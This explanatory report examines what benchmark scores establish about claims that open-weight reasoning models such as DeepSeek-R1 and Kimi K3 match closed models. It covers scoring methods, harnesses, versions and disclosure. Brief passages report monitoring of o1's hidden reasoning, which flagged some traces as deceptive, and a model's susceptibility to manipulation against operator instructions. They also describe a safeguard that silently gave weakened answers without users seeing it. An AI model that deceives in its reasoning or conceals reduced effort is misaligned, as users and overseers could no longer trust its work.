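# Claims that open-weight reasoning models match closed ones: what benchmark scores do and do not establish

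## What is being compared: reasoning models, open weights and benchmarks

A reasoning model is a language model, a program that generates text, trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI announced the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. o1 is a closed model, which outsiders can use only through OpenAI's service or a licensed host. They cannot copy or inspect its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Within months, other developers were publishing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and reporting that these matched o1 or came close. The best known was DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with scores near o1's. A parity claim is a statement that an open-weight model equals or nearly equals a named closed model, and this report examines what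 evidence is needed to support one.

o1 itself is no longer anywhere near the frontier. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced the model, now carries a notice that o1 is deprecated and that its early versions, o1-preview and o1-mini, have gone from the programming interface. "o1-class", meaning comparable to o1 on reasoning tasks, was a high standard in late 2024 and is a low one now. But developers make the same claim about its successors. In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot's own benchmarks put it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The weights followed on 4 November. A month later Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked it first among open-weight models and about three months behind the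 closed leaders.

### What o1 introduced

Users of language models had known since 2022 that a model often does better on a hard question if the prompt tells it to think step by step. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of that technique. OpenAI trained o1 to produce the steps without being told to. By OpenAI's account, o1 also learned during training to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and abandon approaches that weren't working.

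OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with both the computation used to train it and test-time computation, which is the computation a finished model uses to answer. The first relationship was already familiar in machine learning. The second mattered more for what followed, because it means that a model can improve without any change to its parameters when it has longer to work. OpenAI plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the amount used, so later gains in accuracy take more computation than earlier gains of the same size. Because accuracy depends on test-time computation, a reasoning model's test score applies only to a given level of it. OpenAI ran o1 at the maximum setting unless it stated otherwise.

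A developer can use test-time computation for a longer chain of steps or for more attempts. OpenAI's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, shows how much the attempts can affect a score. The company trained a version of o1 further on programming, had it generate many candidate programs for each problem, and submitted fifty per problem, the limit for human contestants. The model scored 213 points when a selection procedure picked the most promising fifty, while fifty picked at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

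At first, o1 had a large lead over open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI found that it beat the best one at the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on a test of graduate-level science and by 29 on hard competition mathematics. It also matters which version of o1 a claim from those months refers to. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, but not the full model. The preview solved 44.6% of the problems on a mathematics exam where the company reported 74.4% for the full model.

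### Two ways to train a reasoning model

Developers have two main ways to turn an ordinary language model into one that reasons at length, and they often use both in succession.

Supervised fine-tuning works by imitation. The developer collects problems together with worked solutions, usually discards the solutions that end in a wrong answer, and trains the model to reproduce the rest word by word, intermediate steps included. Those written steps are reasoning traces, and they have to come from somewhere. People can write them, slowly and at some expense. More often another model does. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is distillation, so in this field distillation is mostly supervised fine-tuning with traces from a stronger model. (OpenAI shows users only a summary of o1's traces, which makes o1 an awkward teacher.)

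Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not require reasoning traces for the model to copy. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program checks each final answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running the model's code against a set of tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failures less likely, without prescribing the steps that lead to an answer.

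This training works only if the model can already solve some of the problems some of the time, because if every attempt fails, the algorithm has no success to reinforce. A program must also be able to mark the answers, which largely explains why mathematics and code came first. The range of tasks has since widened. Moonshot says it built Kimi K3.1 Pro by applying much more reinforcement learning to the earlier Kimi K3, across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

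A model trained to imitate another model's reasoning traces can get the same score as one that learned by trial and error, so the score alone doesn't show how a model was trained.

### Open weights and open recipes

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* likens them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm turns until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model privately, train it further on new data, or retest it under conditions they choose. Retesting is especially useful for checking claims that an open model matches a closed one, though closed models can't be tested as freely.

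However, the weights do not include the training recipe, which is the data, code, settings and sequence of steps that produced them. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Marcus compares an open-weight release to a cake without its recipe, where people can add icing but cannot change the ingredients.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI that makes the distinction exact. To count as open source, a system must come with three things:

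1. Information about the training data, detailed enough "that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".
2. The complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the model, including the settings used.
3. The parameters.

An open-weight release may supply little beyond the weights. The data requirement lets a developer withhold data that it cannot legally share, but the developer must describe all of the data, including where they came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list any data that outsiders can obtain, free or for a fee. Researchers and standards groups still disagree about whether developers should have to disclose more or less.

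Hardly any prominent developer meets the requirement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe the definition requires. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If anything, this makes the finding more believable, because an advocate for open models would be unlikely to seek it out. A permissive licence is not enough to meet the requirement. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report have an approved open-source licence, but that this does not mean they satisfy the definition for AI.

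Mozilla's count covers notable releases, and fully open models exist outside it. Its introduction describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open each part of a model is, lists Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative and Olmo from the American research institute Ai2. Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes how researchers inserted new facts into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and then forget them. Access to training data also lets researchers search it for benchmark questions or for traces that a closed model wrote. If they have only the weights, they have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on either.

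### The benchmarks that recur

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Six benchmarks appear repeatedly in claims about o1 and its successors.

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a fifteen-problem exam for strong US high-school students. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The exam has two versions a year, so "AIME 2024" usually means thirty problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from MATH, an older and mostly easier collection of competition questions. When OpenAI launched o1, it wrote that leading models already scored too high on MATH for the test to distinguish between them, and o1 scored 94.8% on it. If two models both score in the mid-nineties on such a test, they may be equally capable, or the test may have too few hard questions to show a difference.

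GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists wrote them to be difficult for non-specialists, even with a search engine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Epoch AI measured about the same score for Llama 2-70B, an open-weight model from 2023. o1 scored 77.3%, more than the experts with PhDs that OpenAI recruited for comparison.

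Two of the six benchmarks test programming. LiveCodeBench continually collects new problems from programming-contest sites and records their publication dates, so testers can use only those published after a model's training data ends. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, which human programmers screened for fairness. For each task, the model has to edit the project's code so that a set of tests passes.

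Unlike the other benchmarks, ARC-AGI consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. The computer scientist François Chollet designed it to depend as little as possible on knowledge picked up in training, and harder versions have followed.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that measuring all past and present models on a single set is a mistake. That seems true of these six benchmarks, several of which no longer distinguish between the best models. Developers launching models in late 2026 rely more on tests of long practical work, such as Terminal-Bench, in which a model carries out tasks on a computer's command line.

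### One attempt, many attempts, or a vote

Models usually answer with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. There are several ways to score this. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Majority voting marks only the most common final answer across many attempts; "cons@64", short for consensus, means a vote among 64 attempts.

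Suppose a model tries each of two problems ten times. On problem A it gives the right answer four times, and no wrong answer more than twice. On problem B it gives the right answer three times and the same wrong answer five times. If c of n attempts are correct, testers estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct answer. For problem A and k = 2, this gives 1 − 15/45, or 67%.

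| | Correct out of ten | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 4 | 40% | 67% | right |
| Problem B | 3 | 30% | 53% | wrong |
| Score on the test | | 35% | 60% | 50% |

The same twenty answers yield 35%, 60% or 50%. Pass@k gives the highest score, but it assumes someone can recognise the right answer. Voting doesn't require this, but it helps only where the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

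o1's published results vary in just this way. On AIME 2024, OpenAI reported 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a separately trained scoring function chose among 1,000. On the biology questions in GPQA Diamond, voting slightly lowered the score, from 69.2% to 68.4%. A rival that reports 83% on AIME from a vote has equalled o1 if one compares vote with vote, and appears to have beaten it by nine points if one compares with o1's single attempts. Even a fixed label does not guarantee a fixed number: the same post gives GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, 12% on AIME in the text and 9.3% in the table.

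### Four things that "matches o1" can mean

Suppose now that a developer announces that its open-weight model matches o1. The sentence has at least four readings.

1. Equal scores: the two models get about the same marks on the tests that the developer lists.
2. Equal ability: they would do about equally well on new tasks of the same kind, which neither has seen.
3. Equal usefulness: people could replace one with the other in their actual work and lose little.
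4. Equal methods: the developer can train such a model in the way that OpenAI trained o1, without leaning on o1 or another closed model as a teacher.

A table of benchmark results can directly show only that two models score equally. To conclude that they are equally capable, one must also assume that the listed tests are a fair sample. That conclusion does not follow if the test questions were in the training data or if the developer chose the tests after seeing the results.

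Equal usefulness is even harder to infer from benchmark scores, because exams cover so little of what people do with a model. When OpenAI reported that o1 had beaten PhDs on GPQA Diamond, it wrote that this did not make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects. Human raters who compared answers for OpenAI preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks. Cloutier and colleagues assert that "no one" used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the tasks that companies pay closed developers for. "No one" must be an exaggeration, but a model can do well on exams and still find few paying users. A slightly weaker model can also be more useful to some buyers because it is cheaper. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, cost half as much as Claude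 Opus 5.5 when it launched.

Whether open-weight developers have equal methods is largely independent of the other readings of "match". A model distilled from a closed model might equal it on every test and in everyday work, yet its developer might be unable to produce the next model without a new teacher model. A developer could also master the whole method and still score lower for lack of computing power. This reading matters most for forecasting whether open-weight developers could overtake the closed ones or can only follow them.

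## What developers report when they release a model

The first evidence for a parity claim is usually a table in the developer's announcement or technical report, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model. Whether the table shows even equal scores depends on choices the developer made in compiling it, and most of these appear only in footnotes and appendices, if at all.

### DeepSeek-R1 beside o1

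*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares DeepSeek's R1 model with o1-1217, the version of o1 that OpenAI dated 17 December 2024. Six of the tests in that comparison recur in later claims of parity. One is based on Codeforces, a programming-contest site that rates entrants much as chess federations rate players.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-1217 | R1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% | +0.6 |
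| MATH-500 | 97.3% | 96.4% | +0.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 75.7% | −4.2 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 2029 | 2061 | −32 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9% | 63.4% | +2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 48.9% | +0.3 |

DeepSeek drew a fairly narrow conclusion from these results. It described R1 as "on par" with o1-1217 in mathematics and reported a similar trend in contest programming, but conceded that o1 did better on Aider, which tests code editing in several programming languages.

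The full table has twenty benchmarks, ten of which have a score for o1. R1 leads on five of those ten, by at most 2.5 points. It trails on the other five, including by 4.2 points on GPQA Diamond, 8.4 on Aider and 16.9 on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). So R1 had roughly caught up with o1 on tasks that depend mainly on a long chain of steps, but it was much worse at recalling facts.

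DeepSeek copied OpenAI's published figures for o1-1217 because, it said, the model was difficult to access from mainland China. That presumably explains the ten blanks, and it means that every row compares a test run by DeepSeek with one run by OpenAI. DeepSeek documented its own tests well. It capped each answer at 32,768 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and averaged scores over 64 attempts per question on AIME and GPQA Diamond, 16 on MATH-500 and Codeforces, and 8 on LiveCodeBench.

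The comparison also depended on the version of o1. Against the scores in OpenAI's launch post of September 2024, R1 would have led by 5.4 points on AIME 2024 and trailed by 5.8 on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek chose the newer version, which scored higher in mathematics. DeepSeek also had more than one model of its own to report. R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, level with o1, but had a Codeforces rating of only 1444.

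R1's lead of 0.6 points over o1 on AIME 2024 amounts to less than a fifth of one problem. On half of the 2025 exam, which appeared after R1's training, o1 led with an average of 12.0 correct answers out of 15, compared with 11.3 for R1. With so few questions, neither result shows which model is better at mathematics.

### Smaller models, smaller rivals

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it distilled from R1 by training existing open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples. The natural comparison for these is o1-mini, the smaller and cheaper version of o1. The three largest distilled models compare with o1-mini as follows.

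| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 53.8% | 1820 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1481 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1691 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1633 |

The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The 32B and 70B models beat o1-mini on everything except the Codeforces rating, where they are well behind. The 14B model beats o1-mini only in mathematics.

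The table of distilled models in DeepSeek's paper compares them with two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model. DeepSeek wrote that its smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did better than "the best closed-source models". This is true of the two closed models in the table on AIME 2024, a mathematics benchmark, where the small model scored 28.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.0%. It is not true of o1, which is listed at 79.2% elsewhere in the paper. The claim also fails outside mathematics, since the small model scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond and Claude scored 65.0%.

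In March 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B. Its announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), described the model's performance as "comparable to DeepSeek-R1", an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters to QwQ-32B's 32 billion. The team's chart, reproduced in *Compact Reasoning*, showed scores on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench, LiveBench (a broad question set), and one test each of following instructions and calling software functions. QwQ-32B nearly matched R1 and beat o1-mini. But TechTalks' *Alibaba’s QwQ-32B reasoning model matches DeepSeek-R1, outperforms OpenAI o1-mini* (2025) pointed out that it did worse than o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3, and that Qwen's chart omitted all four.

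The claims that QwQ-32B matches R1 and that R1 matches o1 do not establish that QwQ-32B matches o1. A model can be said to match another while scoring slightly lower, and these shortfalls can add up. The two claims also rest on different tests. DeepSeek's table had o1 scores for only two of the five tests in Qwen's chart.

### When one laboratory measures both sides

Copied scores are not a problem when the same company makes both the open and the closed model. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) put the larger one at "near-parity" with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model from the same year, on core reasoning benchmarks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the detailed scores.

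| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, with tools | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| MMLU (college-level exams) | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| Codeforces (rating), with tools | 2622 | 2719 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 16.8% | 23.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 19.0% | 17.7% |
| Tau-Bench Retail (customer-service tasks) | 67.8% | 65.6% |
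| HealthBench (health conversations) | 57.6% | 50.1% |

gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini score within two points of each other on AIME and GPQA Diamond, so "near-parity" is a fair description for mathematics and science questions. The open model falls further behind on practical programming, and further still on facts. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, it answered 49% of the questions wrong, compared with 36% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributed this to its size, since smaller models hold less knowledge of the world. gpt-oss-120b was also easier to manipulate. When users tried to make the models break an instruction from the system's operator, it followed the instruction 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini.

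According to OpenAI's announcement, gpt-oss-120b "matches or exceeds" o4-mini on Codeforces and MMLU and does better on AIME. But in the model card, which OpenAI published the same day, o4-mini scores higher on all three. The AIME claim might refer to runs without tools, for which the card has no o4-mini score, but that would not explain the discrepancy on MMLU.

Even when one developer reports scores for both models, the test conditions can differ. In OpenAI's gpt-oss model card, the AIME 2024 chart shows gpt-oss-20b at 96.0% and the older closed model o3-mini at 87.3%. According to a note, the gpt-oss models could run code, while o3-mini had no tools. Without tools, gpt-oss-20b scored 92.1%, which roughly halves its lead, from 8.7 percentage points to 4.8.

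### Kimi K3 and its 35 benchmarks

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. The launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), has a table of 35 benchmarks, in which the main closed rivals are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 found from this table that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 benchmarks, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

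Moonshot's own headings show which kinds of task these wins come from. In "agentic" tasks, a model works through many steps using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet.

| K3 beats | Coding (8 rows) | Agentic (12) | Reasoning and knowledge (3) | Vision (12) | All (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 12 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

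Vision and agentic tasks make up 24 of the 35 rows. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on every coding and vision row but on only one of the three reasoning and knowledge rows, and it beat Sol on none of those three. The totals might have been quite different if the table had included three vision rows and twelve for reasoning and knowledge.

The 35 rows also cover only 30 separate tests, because five tests appear twice, once with tools and once without. A count of wins gives K3's 0.1-point lead over Fable 5 on one spreadsheet test the same weight as its 9.8-point deficit on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

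scaling01 also listed what was missing. The launch table had no test of working with very long documents, nothing on safety, cybersecurity or biology, and no measure of how many tokens the model needs to reach an answer. Mathematics appeared only inside broader question sets and in MathVision, whose problems include pictures. This gap probably flattered K3, since early results from Epoch AI on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, put it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

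But a developer may also leave out a test on which its model did well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for the downloadable weights, has a longer table that adds a long-document test, on which K3 scored 74.7%, the best of the six models shown. It also adds CritPt, a test of research-level physics, on which K3 scored 23.4%, well below Sol's 32.3% and Fable 5's 28.6%. Of the 45 tests in the longer table, 32 cover vision or agentic tasks, so the overall mix hardly changed.

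K3 beat Sol in 19 rows of its launch table and lost in 14, but Moonshot AI did not treat that majority as an overall ranking. It wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails" both Sol and Fable 5, and acknowledged a "noticeable gap" in user experience. scaling01 accepted that K3's coding was comparable to that of the leading American models, but not that K3 was better overall than Opus 4.8 or Sol. That seems right, and Moonshot did not claim otherwise. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* went further and declared the American lead "gone", partly on the basis of user votes, which measure something different from benchmark scores.

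### Where the numbers in a row come from

To fill in a row of a benchmark table, a developer chooses a version of each rival model and either tests it or copies a published score. A developer that runs the test must also choose an evaluation harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and limits used to run a benchmark. Moonshot's footnotes are unusually detailed and show how much these choices can vary within a single table.

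Moonshot compared K3 with other models on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, using scores from different harnesses. It ran K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code. It copied OpenAI's scores for the GPT models, which were run in Codex, and took the Claude scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which used a third harness. For the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it used the developer's score. Moonshot's rule was to print each rival's best score from any harness, which is generous to the rivals. Still, Fable 5's score rose from 84.6% in the launch table to 88.0% in the later model card, which cut K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3.

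K3's scores on two agentic tests, Toolathlon and APEX-Agents, rose by more than three points between the two tables, moving it from behind both Opus 4.8 and Sol to ahead of them.

Harnesses sometimes make little difference. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, K3 scored 67.5% in Moonshot's harness and 67.3% in the official leaderboard's. On BrowseComp, a web-search test, K3 scored 91.2% when the harness condensed the earlier part of long sessions and 90.4% when it did not. That difference was also small, but Sol's copied score was 90.4%, so one of K3's 19 wins over Sol depends on that setting.

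Hardware can also differ. PostTrainBench requires a model to train another model. According to Moonshot AI's model card, the company ran K3, Fable 5 and Sol on Nvidia's H20 chips, whereas the official test uses the more powerful H100. The scores for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 in the same row are the official ones. The launch post had not mentioned the chips.

Refusals complicate the comparison with Fable 5. When that model declines a request under Anthropic's usage policy, the Claude Code harness passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. This happened on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs on which K3 scored 42% and Fable 5 scored 35%. Moonshot acknowledged that the switch may have lowered Fable 5's score. Refusals are a drawback for a customer who needs those tasks done, but they are much weaker evidence about what Fable 5 can do.

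Scores also depend on reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model works before it answers. On AIME 2025 without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, a range far wider than the gaps between rival models in most release tables. Running every model at its top setting is reasonable, but the top settings are not equivalent. *BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark, tested thirteen models at their top settings. The top setting was "extra-high" for GPT-5.5, "max" for most Claude models, "high" for Google's Gemini and a budget of 63,999 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5.

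Some developers compare their models with a closed model running at less than full effort. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares two mid-sized models with GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort. That may be a reasonable comparison for models with 32 and 36 billion parameters, but readers who remember only "GPT-5.6" will think of something stronger. Luna at medium effort still scored higher on long documents and factual accuracy. R1 also trailed o1 by the most on factual accuracy, and gpt-oss-120b fell short of o4-mini there too.

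The number of attempts affects R1's score, as it did o1's. Taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised R1's AIME 2024 score from 79.8% to 86.7%, but DeepSeek's comparison with o1 used single attempts for both models.

Developers may also include their own tests, which outsiders cannot repeat if the tests are private. Three of K3's 35 rows are Moonshot's own tests. They do not seem to particularly favor K3, which lost to Sol on two of them and to Fable 5 on the third.

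### What outsiders can check

Developers of open-weight models can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that closed developers make the same choices in their own tables, and that outsiders can test closed models only through the developers' own services. Anyone with the hardware can download R1, apply the settings in DeepSeek's appendix and check the reported 79.8%.

Outsiders can test a closed model too, by paying for its service. The larger advantage of open weights is permanence. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study that used language models to imitate survey respondents, notes that researchers can keep an open model unchanged and rerun it indefinitely, while a hosted commercial model can change over time. Researchers can still rerun DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, but not o1-mini, the model they were said to outperform, because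 OpenAI has withdrawn it.

This defence did not apply to K3 on the day of the launch, when the headlines appeared. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that Moonshot had promised the weights for 27 July, and that until then nobody outside the company could inspect or run the model themselves. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that Moonshot later released the weights with a technical report. But Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, and few researchers have that many available.

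Most testers will therefore rent K3 through a hosted service. Institutions can afford this, since *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts the cost of running Artificial Analysis's whole set of tests on K3 at $2,437. But a hosted service brings back some of the uncertainty about what exactly is running.

Downloading the weights lets outsiders check only the open model's scores, not the ones copied from rivals. It also can't show how K3 would do on the tests Moonshot left out until somebody runs them. Outsiders began doing so within a day, through Moonshot's service. The newsletter Interconnects reported that Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third on its index, behind Fable 5 and Sol, the same place Moonshot had given it. Outside results are not guaranteed to agree with the developer's. Three months earlier, according to Axios, the US government's testing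 centre had judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind the leading American systems.

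## What outsiders can know about the closed systems

Outsiders could never check o1's published scores as thoroughly as they can check DeepSeek-R1's. With o1, they could only send questions to a service and read the replies, while OpenAI decided which version of the model answered, how long it could work and how much of its reasoning to show.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1, which is mainly about safety tests, describes the training data in general terms, including public web pages and scientific literature, paywalled and specialised material from partners, and datasets that OpenAI made itself. It does not give the amounts of data, the computation spent on training, or the number of parameters, which anyone can count in an open-weight model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the model released in September 2026, credits work on pre-training,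 reinforcement learning and alignment but gives no figures for any of them.

OpenAI also withholds o1's reasoning traces. It published a few from o1-preview at launch, but users see only a model-written summary. OpenAI's main stated reason was that it hoped to monitor the traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. This works only if the traces accurately reflect what the model is doing, so OpenAI did not want to train the model to keep them polite or within policy. Without that training, the traces may contain things the company would not want to show users, so it hid them. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces has disadvantages, and it trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the traces in its answers to make up for some of them.

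OpenAI did use the traces for monitoring. For the system card, it had another model read the traces behind about 100,000 o1-preview answers, and that model flagged 0.17% of them as deceptive. But competition would have been reason enough to hide the traces, since a rival could train its own model on full traces. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* counts attempts to extract even the summarised thinking of its Fable models as distillation attacks, which its safeguards try to block.

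Outsiders also can't tell whether a closed model's answer comes from one pass at the problem or from several. Testers run an open-weight model themselves, so they know how many attempts it makes, but they can only send a request to a closed model, and the service could generate several solutions and return the best. The difference can be large, as a vote among 64 attempts raised o1's AIME score by nine points. In December 2024 OpenAI began selling o1 pro mode, which, according to *Higher Reasoning*, processes more tokens to produce a more accurate answer. That description could refer to one long chain of steps or many shorter ones.

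### One name, several systems

Between September and December 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, o1-mini, the full o1 and o1 pro mode. The table shows how much the choice of version affects a comparison with DeepSeek-R1. The scores come from OpenAI's launch post, OpenAI's system card and DeepSeek's paper.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces (rating) | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 73.3% | 1258 | 42% |
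| o1-mini | 63.6% | 60.0% | 1820 | 7% |
| o1, as announced in September 2024 | 74.4% | 77.3% | 1673 | – |
| o1-1217 (December 2024) | 79.2% | 75.7% | 2061 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2029 | 30% |

Whether R1 "matches o1" depends on which version of o1 is meant. R1 beats o1-mini on all four tests. It is far ahead of o1-preview in mathematics and contest programming but behind it on science questions and factual recall. Its Codeforces rating is 356 points higher than that of the o1 announced in September and 32 points lower than that of the December version.

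OpenAI's published test results do not always come from the version it sells. For the o1 system card, OpenAI ran most safety tests on the version of 5 December, but it used an earlier, "near-final" version for outside attempts to provoke misbehaviour and for its tests of dangerous capabilities. thezvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card was "largely not testing o1". This criticism is fair for the dangerous-capability tests but too harsh on the safety tests. OpenAI had already stated in the card that the two versions shared a base model and differed only by small improvements.

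Later models also come with a choice of reasoning effort. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the version of its ARC-AGI benchmark made of small games with unstated rules. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With a harness that carries the model's hidden reasoning over from one request to the next, it scored above 96% at every setting. OpenAI's table for Astra gives "the maximum at any effort" for each test. Two scores in the table may therefore come from different settings, and a customer may not be able to get both at any single setting.

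One name can cover several models at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. Customers who reach their usage limit get smaller versions. OpenAI continually retrains the router on how people use the service, so the same question might go to a different model a month later. Testers can bypass the router by using the reasoning model directly through OpenAI's API, but then they are measuring something different from what ChatGPT users get.

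The fallback that complicated Moonshot's comparison with Claude Fable 5 relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each request. When the model launched in June 2026, Anthropic said the classifiers divert requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts at distillation, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but science benchmarks consist largely of questions on such topics. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports two results from the testing firm Vals AI for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. The model scored 93.18% and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but scored 55.56% and came 94th when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. OpenAI measured its open-weight gpt-oss-120b at 80.1%, which is about 13 points below Fable 5's first score and 24.5 points above its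 second.

Testers can correct for a substitution they can see. Through the programming interface, a blocked request produces a refusal unless the tester has set up a fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, evaluators had to search a separate log to see which model had answered. For some requests about AI development, Fable 5 initially gave no sign that a safeguard had been applied. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would still answer, but with its effectiveness deliberately limited. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and later changed the safeguard so that users see the switch. A benchmark on AI research run before the change could have recorded the weakened answers as Fable 5's best work.

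### The two versions of o3

OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 and released a model of that name in April 2025. Between those dates, the only public scores were for a preview that nobody could buy. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that the preview scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, while Fortune (2025) put earlier models such as GPT-4 below 2%. The ARC Prize Foundation verified the preview's results on 100 unpublished puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI. After the release, the foundation tested the new o3 on the same benchmark, and Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath, which Epoch runs.

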